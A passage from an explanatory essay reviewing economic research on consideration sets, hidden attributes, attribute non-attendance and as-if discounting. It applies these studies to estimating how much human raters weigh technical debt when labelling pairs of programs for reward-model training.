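The method can detect inattention only if attention changes with prices. If 20% of customers look at other plans whatever the prices, the rival gets 12% in both cases and the symmetry holds, even though most customers never looked at the rival. The model also assumes that unobserved influences on attention are unrelated to unobserved tastes. This would be wrong if people who dislike their plan are both more likely to look at others and more likely to leave.

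### Bookshop goods and hotels

To test the method against known answers, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl had 149 Yale students make 50 choices each from ten goods sold at the university bookshop. Each screen showed a random selection of the goods at random prices, and expensive goods were more likely to appear. The researchers then estimated the model from the choices alone, as if they did not know which goods each screen had shown.

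A standard model that assumed students had seen all ten goods estimated the effect of a one-dollar price increase on their choices at −0.054. Expensive goods were shown often, which made students seem more tolerant of high prices than they were. Using the goods each student actually saw, the estimate was −0.173. The consideration-set model came much closer to this without that information, giving −0.196 or −0.157 depending on the estimation technique, with standard errors of about 0.03.

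The model was less accurate about goods that seldom appeared. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams, 2017), an earlier working paper from the same project, reports that five of the goods appeared on 18% to 20% of screens, while the model estimated 11% to 14%. Abaluck and Adams also concede that "the game is rigged", because the computer chose which goods to show by the same rule that the model assumes. The experiment shows that the estimation works when attention follows that rule, but people's attention may not follow it.

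The working paper also analysed 2,441 searches on the travel site Expedia that listed hotels in random order and led to a booking. Under a standard model, a hotel's move from tenth place to first was worth as much to users as an $80 cut in the nightly price, which averaged about $160. Users have little apparent reason to value a random position that highly. In the consideration-set model, attention accounted for almost the whole effect, with users considering the first hotel an estimated 53% of the time and the tenth 22%.

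Users did not know that the order was random, so some may have taken a high position as a sign of quality. When Abaluck and Adams included 20 hotels per search instead of ten, or added searches that ended without a booking, position did appear to affect how much users valued a hotel. But the effect was at least 75% smaller than in the standard model.

### Staying with the same insurance plan

The largest application is to Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme for older people. In a sample of about 79,000 people from 2008 and 2009, 93.7% kept the previous year's plan. On average, people could have saved $286 a year by switching to the cheapest plan.

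The standard model assumes that everyone compared every plan, so it can explain why people stayed only if switching was very unpleasant. It put the cost of getting used to a new plan at $1,224. Like a discount rate of 124%, this figure comes from treating inattention as a preference. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's hybrid model put the cost at $287 and estimated that only about 15% of people looked beyond their current plan. People's decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to rivals' premiums, which was the evidence for inattention.

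The two models lead to opposite conclusions about a proposal to move people automatically to the cheapest plan while letting them return. In the standard model, everyone immediately switches back and the policy achieves nothing. In the hybrid model, 96% of those moved stay in the new plan, and the average gain across all customers is $46. If the government moved only people who would save more than the $287 cost, they would gain an average of $479 each. These figures leave out any effort people spend comparing plans because they were moved, and assume that insurers do not change their prices in response.

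Unlike in the bookshop experiment, nobody recorded which plans these people looked at, so the 15% can't be checked directly. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl acknowledge that if their background assumptions are wrong, they could be mistaking some other asymmetry for inattention.

### When the missed thing is a feature

A rater who compares two programs has both on the screen, so she almost certainly considered both. But she may miss a feature of one of them. Economists use the term "attribute non-attendance" for ignoring one feature of the options while comparing them on the others.

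Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that anyone who considers an option sees all its relevant features. A rater who reads both programs but overlooks the technical debt in one would therefore count as fully informed. The symmetry test may not detect her oversight either because, as Abaluck and Adams point out, people who ignore a feature to the same degree in every option create no asymmetry.

In *A Method to Estimate Discrete Choice Models*, Abaluck and Compiani (2021) model choices in which people can see most features of each option but have to search for one of them. The analyst knows the value of that hidden feature for every option but not who looked for it.

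A shopper choosing breakfast cereal can see the price of each box, but has to turn the box round to read about nutrition. A standard analysis compares how strongly sales respond to nutrition and to price. This understates how much shoppers value nutrition, because those who never turn the box round cannot respond to it.

Abaluck and Compiani solve this by looking at the most nutritious cereal. If a change in its nutrition changes a shopper's choice, she must have read its label. They assume that shoppers check products in order of "visible utility", meaning how appealing each product is before any search. She must therefore also have read the label of every cereal that looked more appealing than this one. Any cereal she skipped looked less appealing and is also less nutritious, so it cannot be the best choice for her. This means she chooses as a fully informed shopper would, even if she read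 only two labels.

Let s₁ be the share of the most nutritious cereal, z its hidden feature (nutrition) and x a visible one, with subscripts 1 for this cereal and 2 for a rival. If α is the true weight of the visible feature and β that of the hidden one, then

β/α = (∂²s₁/∂z₁∂z₂) / (∂²s₁/∂z₁∂x₂).

The numerator and denominator are both changes in ∂s₁/∂z₁, the response of the cereal's share to its own nutrition. The numerator is the change when the rival becomes more nutritious, and the denominator is the change when the rival's visible feature improves. Only shoppers who choose as if informed contribute to ∂s₁/∂z₁, so the ratio measures how much weight they give nutrition relative to the visible feature.

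The analyst does not need to know why people stop searching. The formula holds whether a shopper weighs the benefit of reading another label against the effort, stops at the first acceptable cereal, or reads every label.

#### Hidden discounts on books

Abaluck and Compiani tested the method on 93 people recruited online, who each made 40 choices from sets of three e-books. The books cost between $11 and $15, less a discount of up to $10. In ten of the choices, participants could see the discounts. In the other 30, they had to pay between 10 and 50 cents to reveal each discount, and they could choose only a book whose discount they had revealed.

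A dollar off the price and a dollar of discount are worth the same, so the ratio of their weights should be 1. The ratio was 0.986 when the discounts were visible. When participants had to pay to see the discounts, the standard method gave 0.683, as if a dollar of discount were worth 68 cents. If the discounts had been due a year later, an analyst might have read the same figure as a discount rate of 46% a year.

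The new method gave 1.032 (standard error 0.102) for the same 2,790 choices with hidden discounts. It also predicted that participants would get an extra 66 cents of discount per choice if they could see all the discounts, close to the actual 69 cents. Participants could reveal the discounts in any order, so the researchers did not force them to search by visible appeal.

#### Limits for pairwise labels

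The method also assumes that people examine an option before choosing it. The experiment did enforce this, but a rater can pick a program because it runs and has clear comments, without looking for debt in either program.

Raters may also search in an order that violates the method's assumptions. They may begin with whichever output is on the left, or look hardest at the one they trust least. Some will guess the hidden feature from the visible ones, for example by assuming that neatly formatted code is easy to maintain. Abaluck and Compiani extend their proof to some of these cases, but the analyst then has to know what else guides the search.

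Another problem is that the method needs a lot of data. Abaluck and Compiani simulated 20,000 choices for each of four types of search, with a true ratio of 1. With three options, the standard errors were below 0.08. With two options, as in a pairwise label, they ranged from 0.19 to 0.54. A version that assumed more about the shape of the choice probabilities reduced the two-option standard errors to between 0.10 and 0.19. The method also needs hidden costs of many different sizes, but a labelling project may record only whether a program has a flaw.

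Even when the method works, it estimates only the total weight D of a noticed cost relative to the visible features, and it can't separate D into concern and patience.

Testing whether some people missed the hidden feature needs weaker assumptions than the rest of the approach. If everyone is fully informed and weighs the features the same way as everyone else, the standard ratio and the new one should match, however people search. A gap between the two ratios is then evidence that some people missed the hidden feature. But if people differ in how much they care about that feature, a gap can appear even when nobody missed anything.

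### A variable that shifts attention but not value

Researchers more often separate attention from value with a variable that affects only one of them. According to Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, an analyst generally needs one variable that changes what people consider but not what they value, and another that does the reverse, but such variables are often questionable. Advertising, for example, may make a product more attractive as well as tell people that it exists. Price may also affect what people consider, because a shopper who expects to save a lot has more reason to look around.

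Varying a flaw's position is a promising way to change whether raters notice it. A duplicated function is equally hard to maintain at the top or bottom of a file, but raters are more likely to read the top. Telling raters to look for technical debt is less suitable because it also implies that debt matters.

The model of the two raters shows how much such a variable can reveal. Suppose raters choose a program over its rival 73% of the time when it has no debt. With debt near the bottom of the file, they choose it 60% of the time, a fall of 13 percentage points. With the same debt near the top, they choose it 42.5% of the time, a fall of 31 points. Each fall equals

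p × (L(b) − L(b − Dc)),

which is the earlier formula for information about running costs, with p rising from zero. Position changes only p, so the rest of the expression cancels when we divide one fall by the other. Raters are about 2.3 times as likely to notice the debt near the top.

That still doesn't determine the level of p. If everyone notices the debt near the top, then 43% notice it near the bottom, and with b = 1 and c = 3 the total weight D is 0.43. If raters instead give a noticed debt its full weight (D = 1), only 50% notice it near the top and 22% near the bottom. With a two-year delay and a concern weight of 1, the implied discount rate could be from zero to 52% a year.

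To narrow the range to a single answer, the experimenter needs a condition in which practically every rater notices the debt. This condition serves the same purpose as the price increase that gets every insurance customer's attention. A message describing the debt in plain words might work, but it could also make raters care more about the debt.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl cite a proof by Manzini and Mariotti that choices reveal both preferences and attention if the analyst sees what people pick from every possible subset of the options, which is rarely possible outside an experiment. They also cite Barseghyan and colleagues, who place no restriction on how consideration sets form and so get a range of possible answers rather than a single one. Records of eye movements or search rankings can help, but Abaluck and Adams-Prassl recommend treating them as imperfect indicators of what a person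 considered.

### Putting the same debt in both outputs

The experimenter can also run a simpler test by putting the same debt in both outputs of a pair. This version is an illustration derived from the model of the two raters, not a published method.

Suppose two programs are free of debt, and one has a visible advantage of b = 1. Raters choose this favoured program with probability L(1), or 73%. The experimenter then adds a maintenance cost c to both. If a rater notices everything and costs simply add up, the difference between the programs is

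(b − Dc) − (0 − Dc) = b.

The debt cancels, so the favoured program still wins 73% of the time for any weight D. A very impatient rater and a perfectly patient one therefore give the same result.

An inattentive rater may notice the debt in one program and miss it in the other. Let p = 0.216 and Dc = 3, as for the inattentive rater in the earlier example, and suppose the rater notices each debt independently of the other.

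| What the rater notices | How often | Favoured program wins |
|---|---|---|
| Neither debt | 61.5% | 73% |
| Both debts | 4.7% | 73% |
| Only the debt in the favoured program | 16.9% | 12% |
| Only the debt in the other program | 16.9% | 98% |

The weighted average is 67%. The two kinds of one-sided noticing are equally common, but their effects don't cancel, because the favoured program drops 61 points when the rater notices only that program's debt and gains just 25 when the rater notices only its rival's. An experimenter would need roughly 880 independent labels for the clean pair and as many for the indebted pair to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 73% to 67% at the usual 5% significance level.

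#### Raters who care to different degrees

Abaluck and Compiani's comparison of two ratios can give a false alarm when people differ in how much they care about the hidden feature. The identical-debt test avoids this. For example, everyone in a group might notice the debt, but 21.6% give it full weight and the rest give it none. When only the favoured program has debt, this group chooses it 60% of the time, just as the inattentive rater does. When both programs have the same debt, it cancels out for each member, so each member, and therefore the group, chooses the favoured program 73% of the time.

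Raters may also disagree about how large the visible advantage is. That doesn't matter if the experimenter assigns them at random to the clean or the indebted pair, because the same mixture of opinions then affects both results.

#### What the test misses

The share falls only if some raters notice exactly one of the two debts. If every rater notices both or neither, it stays at 73%, however many notice neither, so an unchanged share does not prove that raters noticed everything. Raters are likely to notice both or neither when the problem is a lack of knowledge. A reviewer who does not know that the password algorithm MD5 is weak will miss it in both programs. A rater who spots a duplicated function in one program may also look for it in the other. The test is better suited to lapses of attention, such as skimming past a line in one program but not in the other.

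Raters who searched as Abaluck and Compiani assume would also pass the test. They would check the more appealing program first, find the debt, and either stop there or check the other program and find the same debt. Either way, they would keep the first program. The test detects raters who treat a program as clean because they have not seen anything wrong with it.

A fall in the share does not determine the noticing probability either. Raters who notice each debt 78.4% of the time are just as likely to notice exactly one of the two debts as raters who notice each 21.6% of the time, so both produce a share of 67%. Raters who notice half of the debts and weigh each at Dc = 2 also produce 67%. Labels for pairs with debt in only one program would help to tell these cases apart.

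Finally, costs may not add up. A rater who sees serious debt in both programs may decide that both are poor and care less about the visible difference. If that reduced the favoured program's advantage from 1 to 0.7, even raters who noticed both debts would choose it only 67% of the time. To check for this, the experimenter could tell another group of raters about both debts before they choose. If 73% of that group choose the favoured program, the debts do cancel once raters know about them, and missed debts become the more likely explanation for the first group's lower share.

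## Asking choosers what they knew or ignored

Telling raters about a debt changes what they know. Researchers can instead wait until people have chosen and then ask what they knew. Handel and Kolstad (2013), in *Health Insurance for “Humans”*, surveyed employees who had recently picked a health plan and linked each person's answers to that person's choice. Once the researchers took the answers into account, the employees seemed much less averse to risk than their choices alone had suggested.

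Researchers who run choice surveys about travel and shopping often ask people whether they ignored a feature, or try to infer this from their repeated choices. With either method, it is hard to tell someone who ignored a feature from someone who cared little about it.

### Two health plans with the same doctors

The employees worked for an American firm with about 55,000 staff, which offered two main health plans. Under the generous plan, employees paid nothing for treatment by doctors in the plan's network. Under the high-deductible plan, a family paid the first $3,750 of its medical bills and 10% of the rest, up to a total of $6,250 a year. In return, the firm put $3,750 into a health savings account for the family. A healthy family could come out $3,750 ahead, and a very sick one could lose at most $2,500. Both plans covered the same doctors and treatments.

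Only 11% of employees were in the high-deductible plan in 2011. Handel and Kolstad calculate that 35% would have been better off in it that year if they had added no money of their own to the account, and 60% if they had added half the permitted tax-free amount.

An economist who has only the firm's records would probably attribute this to risk aversion. Suppose a family has an even chance of gaining $3,750 or losing $2,500 by switching. It would gain $625 on average, so if it refuses, the economist concludes that it dislikes risk. But the family may wrongly believe that it would lose access to its doctors, and value that access at $2,300 a year. It would then refuse even if it were indifferent to risk.

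To find out what employees believed, the plans' administrator sent about thirty multiple-choice questions to 4,500 of them in early 2012, a few months after they chose a plan. People in the high-deductible plan were overrepresented among those contacted, so Handel and Kolstad reweighted the 1,661 responses to match the workforce.

| Question about the high-deductible plan | Correct | Wrong | Not sure |
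|---|---|---|---|
| How much must you pay before the plan contributes? | 27% | 22% | 51% |
| What share of later bills do you pay? | 19% | 26% | 56% |
| What is the most you can pay in a year? | 18% | 22% | 60% |
| How much does the firm put into your account? | 31% | 20% | 49% |
| How does its network of doctors compare with the other plan's? | 35% | 19% | 47% |
| Do you keep the money in the account after the year ends? | 76% | 9% | 15% |

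About half of the firm's employees earned at least $125,000 a year, so people with less money and education might well have known even less.

Among employees who knew that both plans had the same doctors, 23% chose the high-deductible plan, compared with 17% of those who were not sure and 6% of those who thought the generous plan had more doctors. Judging by their actual medical bills, similar proportions of all three groups would have gained from the high-deductible plan, so differences in health do not explain the pattern.

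### How the estimate of risk aversion fell

Handel and Kolstad modelled how much an employee values the money left after paying for insurance and care. If that amount is x, its value is

u(x) = −(1/γ) × exp(−γx),

where a higher γ means a stronger dislike of risk. They used past medical claims to estimate each family's chances of having bills of different sizes, and assumed that families choose the plan with the higher average value of u. In the simplest version of the model, γ has to explain nearly all of the reluctance to take the high-deductible plan.

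The fuller version also uses the survey. For the high-deductible plan,

x = W − P − s − hZ,

where W is the family's wealth, P is the premium (negative here, because the firm pays the family) and s is what the family spends on care. Z is 1 if the employee lacks a particular piece of information and 0 otherwise, so h is the number of dollars by which lacking it lowers the plan's value. Well-informed employees' choices determine γ, and comparing them with similar employees who lack the information gives h. The model has several such terms, including some for the paperwork that employees expected.

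Handel and Kolstad also accounted for inertia, the tendency to stay in last year's plan, which they estimated by comparing existing employees with new ones, who had no previous plan.

γ is easier to interpret as a coin toss. The average employee wins $1,000 on heads and loses some amount on tails, and the table gives the largest loss she would accept. Someone indifferent to risk would accept a loss of up to $1,000. The last column gives the average harm from added risk if the firm moved everyone in the generous plan to the high-deductible one.

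| What the model includes | Largest acceptable loss | Harm from added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Health risk and plan terms only | $367 | $511 |
| The same, with inertia | $813 | $148 |
| The same, with survey answers but no inertia | $914 | $62 |
| The same, with both | $920 | $62 |

Adding the survey answers to the model with inertia reduced average γ from 0.00023 to 0.000086, a fall of about 62%. Inertia alone also lowered γ a lot, but the answers lower it almost as much without inertia in the model. The two explanations overlap, perhaps because people who know little about an alternative tend to keep their current option, so we cannot say how much of the fall each explains.

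False beliefs about doctors had the largest effect. Employees who thought the generous plan had more doctors valued the high-deductible plan about $2,300 less than those who knew the truth. Among employees who strongly disliked paperwork, each hour they expected to spend on it lowered the high-deductible plan's value to them by about $139. In the full model, not knowing the plan's financial terms had no clear effect.

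The 2015 version in the *American Economic Review* also concludes that measures of information and hassle predict choices, and that including them meaningfully changes the estimates of risk preferences.

#### What the lower estimate means for the firm

The firm withdrew the generous plan in 2013. Handel and Kolstad estimate the harm from the added risk at $62 per person, but the estimate rises to $148 if their model leaves out the survey answers. Neither figure includes the $726 that these employees would lose on average even if they were indifferent to risk, because the firm's payment would not fully cover their extra bills. Many therefore had a sound financial reason to prefer the generous plan.

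Firms make such changes partly because they hope employees who pay more for care will use less of it. If all the care employees gave up were worthless, the change would be worthwhile when the price elasticity of care (the percentage fall in use for a 1% rise in price) was above 0.197 in the model with inertia, or 0.178 with the survey answers added. A well-known experiment by RAND, an American research organisation, estimated the elasticity at 0.18, so only the model with survey answers would support the change. If patients instead valued the lost care at what they would have paid for it, the thresholds would rise to 0.286 and 0.258, and neither model would support the change. These thresholds assume that employees would not face the extra paperwork they feared.

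#### Which came first, the choice or the knowledge

Because the survey came after the choice, some employees may have given answers that justified their choice. Handel and Kolstad see little sign of this. When asked about the financial terms of the high-deductible plan, people in the generous plan mostly said they were not sure. And 71% of them knew that money in the savings account carries over to the next year, an advantage of the plan they had rejected.

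It is harder to rule out that preferences affected knowledge. An employee who always meant to keep the generous plan had little reason to study the other one. Handel and Kolstad assume that risk aversion is unrelated to knowledge among employees of the same age, sex and income. They acknowledge that cautious people may do more research, or that financially skilled people may be better informed and more willing to take risks. If so, the estimate of γ would still hold for informed employees, but the dollar value attached to ignorance would partly reflect differences in risk aversion.

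One result suggests this may be happening. When Handel and Kolstad combined the answers into a single score, the least informed quarter of employees valued the high-deductible plan about $6,800 less than the best informed quarter did. That is more than the $6,250 difference between a family's best and worst financial outcomes under the plan. Very few people in the least informed quarter chose the plan, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, ignorance of the plan's terms probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

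### Caution there, impatience here

Without survey answers, the effect of whatever people did not know is included in the insurance model's estimate of its one preference parameter, γ, so ignorance looks like caution. The full-attention model of raters has the same problem with its discount factor, δ, which makes ignorance look like impatience.

Handel and Kolstad learn about risk aversion from employees who knew the facts. An analyst can similarly learn the total weight D from raters known to have noticed the debt. This approach has the same difficulty as theirs, because raters who notice debt may also care more about it.

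However, the employees' most costly mistake was to imagine a drawback that the high-deductible plan did not have, whereas a rater who misses technical debt overlooks a real one. Handel and Kolstad also stress that in another setting, missing information could make people look less risk-averse than they are, rather than more. If employees had noticed the firm's $3,750 payment but not the $3,750 deductible, more of them would have chosen the high-deductible plan and seemed less risk-averse. Similarly, a rater who misses a bug that makes the clean code fail today will choose that code more often and seem more patient than she is.

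Handel and Kolstad deliberately leave the effect of ignorance out of their estimate of harm. An employee's false belief about which doctors a plan covers affects which plan she picks, but not which doctors she can see afterwards. Similarly, code with technical debt is just as hard to change whether or not a rater noticed the debt. This is a reason to train a reward model on the weight that informed raters give to debt.

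### A group with a weight of zero

In a typical choice survey, each person makes about ten choices between hypothetical options, such as train journeys with different fares and travel times. Everyone sees the same list of features for every option, but some people may still ignore one of the features. This is the attribute non-attendance described earlier.

The standard way to measure this is a latent-class model, which assumes that respondents belong to groups the analyst cannot observe directly. For a single feature, one group gives it a weight β, which the analyst estimates, and the other gives it a weight of exactly zero. If a is the share of respondents in the zero group, the probability of one person's whole series of choices is

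(1 − a) × P(choices | β) + a × P(choices | 0).

The analyst finds the values of a and β that make the recorded choices most probable, and interprets a as the share of people who ignored the feature. With several features, the model needs one group for each combination of used and ignored features, so six features require 2⁶ = 64 groups.

The formula resembles the one for the inattentive rater, with *a* in place of 1 − *p*. But in this model a person either always uses a feature or never does, so her repeated choices give evidence about whether she uses it.

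Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It’s not that I don’t care, I just don’t care very much*, cite one study in which 90% of respondents apparently ignored cost and another in which 61% did. These results are hard to believe, because someone who truly ignored cost would pay any amount for the smallest improvement.

### People who care, but not very much

Hess and colleagues argue that the zero group also includes people who gave the feature a little weight. The standard model allows only two weights for each feature, zero and one other value, and someone who cares slightly is often closer to zero.

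The impatient rater from the earlier example shows how this happens. She notices the debt every time but gives it a total weight of D = 0.2. Suppose she picks the indebted code in six of ten comparisons. If the model has one group that gives debt zero weight and another that gives it full weight (D = 1), her choices are about 460 times as probable under zero weight as under full weight, so the model would almost certainly count her among the raters who ignored debt.

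A model that also allowed a weight of 0.2 would fit her only slightly better, since her ten choices are about 1.5 times as probable with D = 0.2 as with D = 0. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the analyst would need about 73 comparisons from her on average, even if he knew b and c exactly. If the maintenance cost were c = 10 instead of 3, about seven would be enough, because even a small weight would then change her choices a lot.

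#### Three surveys

Hess and colleagues tested their objection on surveys of 368 British rail and bus commuters, 996 British rail commuters and 915 respondents recruited by the Latin American airline LAN. Each person made eight or ten choices, each among three options.

They first estimated the weights in both groups freely, so the second group's weights could still come out at zero if enough people really had ignored the feature. In all three surveys this model fitted much better than the standard one, improving the log-likelihood (a measure of fit) by 106 to 137 points. Chance alone would rarely improve it by more than about 7. Of the 18 lower weights, 13 were significantly different from zero.

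Hess and colleagues then combined the two ideas in a model that keeps a group with a weight of zero but lets the weight vary continuously among everyone else. It assumes that these other weights follow a lognormal distribution, in which many people have small weights and a few have very large ones. The estimated share of people who ignored a feature fell for all 18 weights and reached zero for five. The table gives ten of the 18.

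| Survey | Feature | Ignored it (standard model) | Ignored it (combined model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail and bus | Travel time | 53% | 0% |
| Rail and bus | Fare | 44% | 0% |
| Rail and bus | Crowding | 79% | 0% |
| Rail and bus | Text messages about delays | 76% | 60% |
| Rail | Travel time | 42% | 11% |
| Rail | Fare | 39% | 16% |
| Rail | Free wifi | 94% | 80% |
| Airline | Fare | 25% | 9% |
| Airline | Frequent flyer benefits | 64% | 47% |
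| Airline | Refunds for unused tickets | 81% | 72% |

The high figures for wifi and refunds are plausible, since many travellers have no use for either. But Hess and colleagues find it problematic that 16% of rail commuters and 9% of air travellers seem to ignore the fare.

The combined model may make the opposite error and undercount the people who ignore a feature. A lognormal distribution can give many people a weight very close to zero, so the model may count someone who never read the fare as someone who cared slightly about it. Hess and colleagues acknowledge that the shares depend on the distribution they chose. Their results are strong evidence that the standard model overstates how many people ignore a feature, but weaker evidence of how many actually do.

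#### Simulations and later surveys

Yoo (2012) makes a similar objection using simulated examples in *The confounding effects of consumer heterogeneity on model-based inference of attribute non-attendance*. People's tastes vary in ways the analyst has not modelled, and the fitting procedure uses the groups to approximate that variation. The share at zero is therefore "necessarily ambiguous" and may reflect varied tastes even if nobody ignored anything.

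Non-attendance still appears after allowing for differences in taste. Yegoryan, Guhl and Paetz (2023), in *When Zeros Count*, compared five models in ten applications and found it in all ten, including simple choices and high-stakes decisions.

They also found that overlooking the fact that some people ignore a feature can make tastes look more or less varied than they are. Suppose half of the people who use a feature give it a weight of 4 and the other half give it 6, so the variance of their weights is 1. If an equal number of people ignore the feature and the analyst counts their weights as zero, the variance across everyone is 6.75. If half of the users instead like the feature, with a weight of 2, and half dislike it, with a weight of −2, the same mistake lowers the variance from 4 to 2.

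Technical debt is the first kind of feature, because hardly anyone wants it for its own sake. When some raters miss it, an analyst who assumes they all noticed it will tend to overestimate how much raters disagree about maintenance.

None of these models can explain why a weight is zero. A commuter may never have read the line about wifi (p = 0), or she may have read it but have no use for wifi (D = 0).

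### Why people say they ignored a feature

Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2011), in *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, asked respondents who said they had ignored a feature why they had done so. Some said it did not matter to them, some said they wanted to make the choice simpler, and others gave reasons that amounted to a protest. Someone might, for example, refuse on principle to put a price on clean water.

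If the feature did not matter to someone, a weight of zero is her real preference. Alemu and colleagues warn that leaving such people out of the analysis could make the feature look more important than it is. But we can learn almost nothing from a protest about how much a person values the feature.

The feature still affected the choices of the people who wanted to simplify, so they had not ignored it completely. Alemu and colleagues therefore recommend reducing its weight for these respondents but not setting it to zero. This supports Hess and colleagues' suspicion that people who say they ignored a feature often just cared less about it.

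But a weak effect is as ambiguous here as in a rater's labels. Two respondents could both truthfully say they had mostly ignored the feature to save effort, even if one always considered it but gave it little weight and the other considered it only occasionally. A follow-up question about reasons can identify people who don't care about the feature at all, but it doesn't measure p and D for the rest.

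Respondents also can't report ignoring something unless they know it was there. The survey listed every feature, so a person who ignored the fare could still say so afterwards, but a rater who never saw a duplicated function can't. If a researcher asks the rater whether she ignored the duplication, she learns about it from the question and may then say that it didn't matter.

### Comparing answers with choices and eye movements

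Even for listed features, what people say does not always match what they do. Yegoryan, Guhl and Klapper (2018), in *Inferring Attribute Non-Attendance Using Eye Tracking in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, point out that people's statements about which features they ignored depend on memory, beliefs and motivation. They cite a study by Scarpa and colleagues in which a latent-class model based on choices outperformed one that took these statements at face value. In a model used by Hole and colleagues, saying that you ignored a feature changes the estimated probability that you did, but does not make it certain.

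Eye tracking doesn't rely on people's memory, but researchers still have to decide how much looking counts as attention. Balcombe and colleagues counted a feature as ignored in a choice if a person's eyes rested on it fewer than twice. If a person ignored a feature in more than half of the choices, they treated that person as ignoring it in all of them. Yegoryan, Guhl and Klapper caution that such cutoffs can affect the results, and that one cutoff may not suit every feature, since a picture and a number take different amounts of looking.

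They let the probability that a person had used a feature depend on how much the person looked at it, rather than setting a fixed limit. Their model also allows for differences in taste, as Hess and colleagues recommend. In two product surveys with six features each, most people used only three or four, and almost nobody used all six. The more people looked at a feature, the more likely they were to have used it.

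The model produced much the same overall pattern without the eye-tracking data, which mainly helped to show which individuals had ignored which features. That is encouraging for labelling projects that cannot track raters' eyes. But people in the surveys chose repeatedly between options with a known list of features, and a rater who compares two programs has no such list.

What people already care about also affects where they look. Yegoryan, Guhl and Klapper cite research in which respondents became more selective as a survey went on. When information always appeared in the same place, people looked more often at what was important to them and less often at the rest. So when respondents in choice surveys ignore information, they may often do so deliberately. Technical debt has no fixed place on the screen, so a rater cannot skip it in this way, but she can decide not to search for it.

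Familiarity may also have opposite effects in the two settings. Yegoryan, Guhl and Klapper cite a study by Heidenreich and colleagues in which people who knew a product category well ignored more features. An experienced shopper may know which features she can safely skip. In Braz's experiments, familiarity seemed to help reviewers recognise a vulnerability.

#### Questions with a right answer

Handel and Kolstad's survey avoided some of these problems by asking about facts. An employee can say whether two plans cover the same doctors without recalling how she made her decision, and the researchers can check her answer. Similarly, a rater asked "Did you consider maintenance?" may say yes because the question suggests that answer, but it is harder to answer "Which program repeats a function that the project already has?" without having seen the duplicate.

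Timing matters more for raters than it did for the employees. If the code is still on the screen, the question may prompt a rater to go back and find the duplicate they had missed. Hiding the code first would prevent this, but some raters would then forget what they had seen, and others would guess. A "not sure" option should reduce the guessing. Having raters flag problems while they compare the programs avoids the delay.

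Asking raters about duplication also alerts them to look for it in the next comparison. To measure their usual attention, a project could ask each rater only once, after her last comparison. Each rater would then give only one answer, so the project would need many raters to estimate p for each kind of flaw.

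## Evaluators who are patient but poorly informed

A rater who can say which program repeats an existing function has noticed the duplicate, but she may underestimate how much work it will cause in two years. She may then accept the duplicate even though she is perfectly patient. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) shows that her choices can look exactly like impatience. Reward learning has the same difficulty whenever raters have to predict an output's consequences or can see only some of them.

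### How an uncertain forecast shrinks a cost

One of Gabaix and Laibson's examples is a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving would mean a loss of 2 for her, and hitting the pothole would mean a loss of 4. But the loss from most potholes is about 1, and from so far away she can hardly tell how big this one is, so she relies mainly on experience. With the paper's numbers, drivers estimate the loss at 1.3 on average and drive on. They care about the damage and would have swerved if they had known how large it would be.

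A rater who tries to imagine maintenance work two years away is in a similar position. Suppose the true cost is c and falls due in t years. Her impression of it is

s = c + noise.

The noise averages zero, so she is not an optimist, but its variance is N × t, which grows in proportion to the delay. She also knows from experience that costs of this kind have an average of m and a variance of V. If both distributions are bell curves, her best estimate is a weighted average of the impression and the usual cost:

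estimate = D(t) × s + (1 − D(t)) × m.

Bayes' rule weights each source of information by one divided by its variance, so the impression's share is

D(t) = (1/Nt) / (1/Nt + 1/V) = V / (V + Nt) = 1 / (1 + at),

where a = N/V. Gabaix and Laibson call this an as-if discount function. When m is zero, her estimates average D(t) × c, just as if she had discounted the cost for delay. Zero is a reasonable value for m if she measures costs relative to ordinary code.

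With V = 4 and N = 8, for example, a is 2. At a delay of two years, D = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so a cost of 3 looks like 0.6 on average. If the indebted code has a visible advantage of 1, as before, this rater picks it about 60% of the time, like the impatient rater in the earlier example. (Her estimates vary from one occasion to the next, but that lowers the figure by only about a percentage point.)

The two raters differ at other delays.

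| Delay | Forecaster's weight | Her implied discount rate | Impatient rater's weight | Her implied discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.33 | 200% | 0.45 | 124% |
| Two years | 0.20 | 124% | 0.20 | 124% |
| Four years | 0.11 | 73% | 0.04 | 124% |

Economists call the forecaster's falling discount rate hyperbolic discounting. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Many economists attribute such reversals to weak self-control, but in this model they come from imperfect foresight. The forecaster could match the impatient rater at every delay only if the variance of the noise rose exponentially, an assumption Gabaix and Laibson consider heroic.

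They also prove that choices alone would mislead an economist who knows how good or bad each outcome really is but assumes that people know it too. This "confused social scientist" would estimate the curve D(t) and mistake it for a time preference.

### A noticed cost of the wrong size

The forecaster would flag the debt every time (p = 1), so she has not missed it. She is also patient (δ = 1), and she would mind the cost in full if it fell due at once (w = 1). The earlier formula for total weight, D = w × δ^t, therefore gives 1, but her choices reflect a weight of 0.2. An analyst who used her flags to confirm that she had noticed the debt would wrongly attribute the low weight to impatience or lack of concern.

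Gabaix and Laibson argue that as-if discounting is not evidence of what people ultimately want, because it would disappear if they were fully informed. A reward model meant to serve the forecaster should therefore count the debt as 3. If she were truly impatient, developers would have to decide whether to respect that preference.

One way to identify her is to ask how many days of work the debt will cause. An impatient rater can give an accurate answer and still choose the indebted code, but the forecaster's answer will be too low when the debt is serious. Gabaix and Laibson propose a similar comparison of people's forecasts with experts' forecasts and with what actually happens. They warn that experts also have trouble predicting the future.

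Small costs provide another clue, because the forecaster shifts her estimate towards the usual cost, which may not be zero. Suppose she expects a typical flaw to cost 1, and again gives her own impression a weight of 0.2. She then estimates a serious flaw that will cost 3 at 1.4, and a trivial one that will cost 0.2 at 0.84, more than four times its true size. The further away the trivial cost is, the larger it looks to her. Gabaix and Laibson call this anti-discounting, and impatience cannot produce it.

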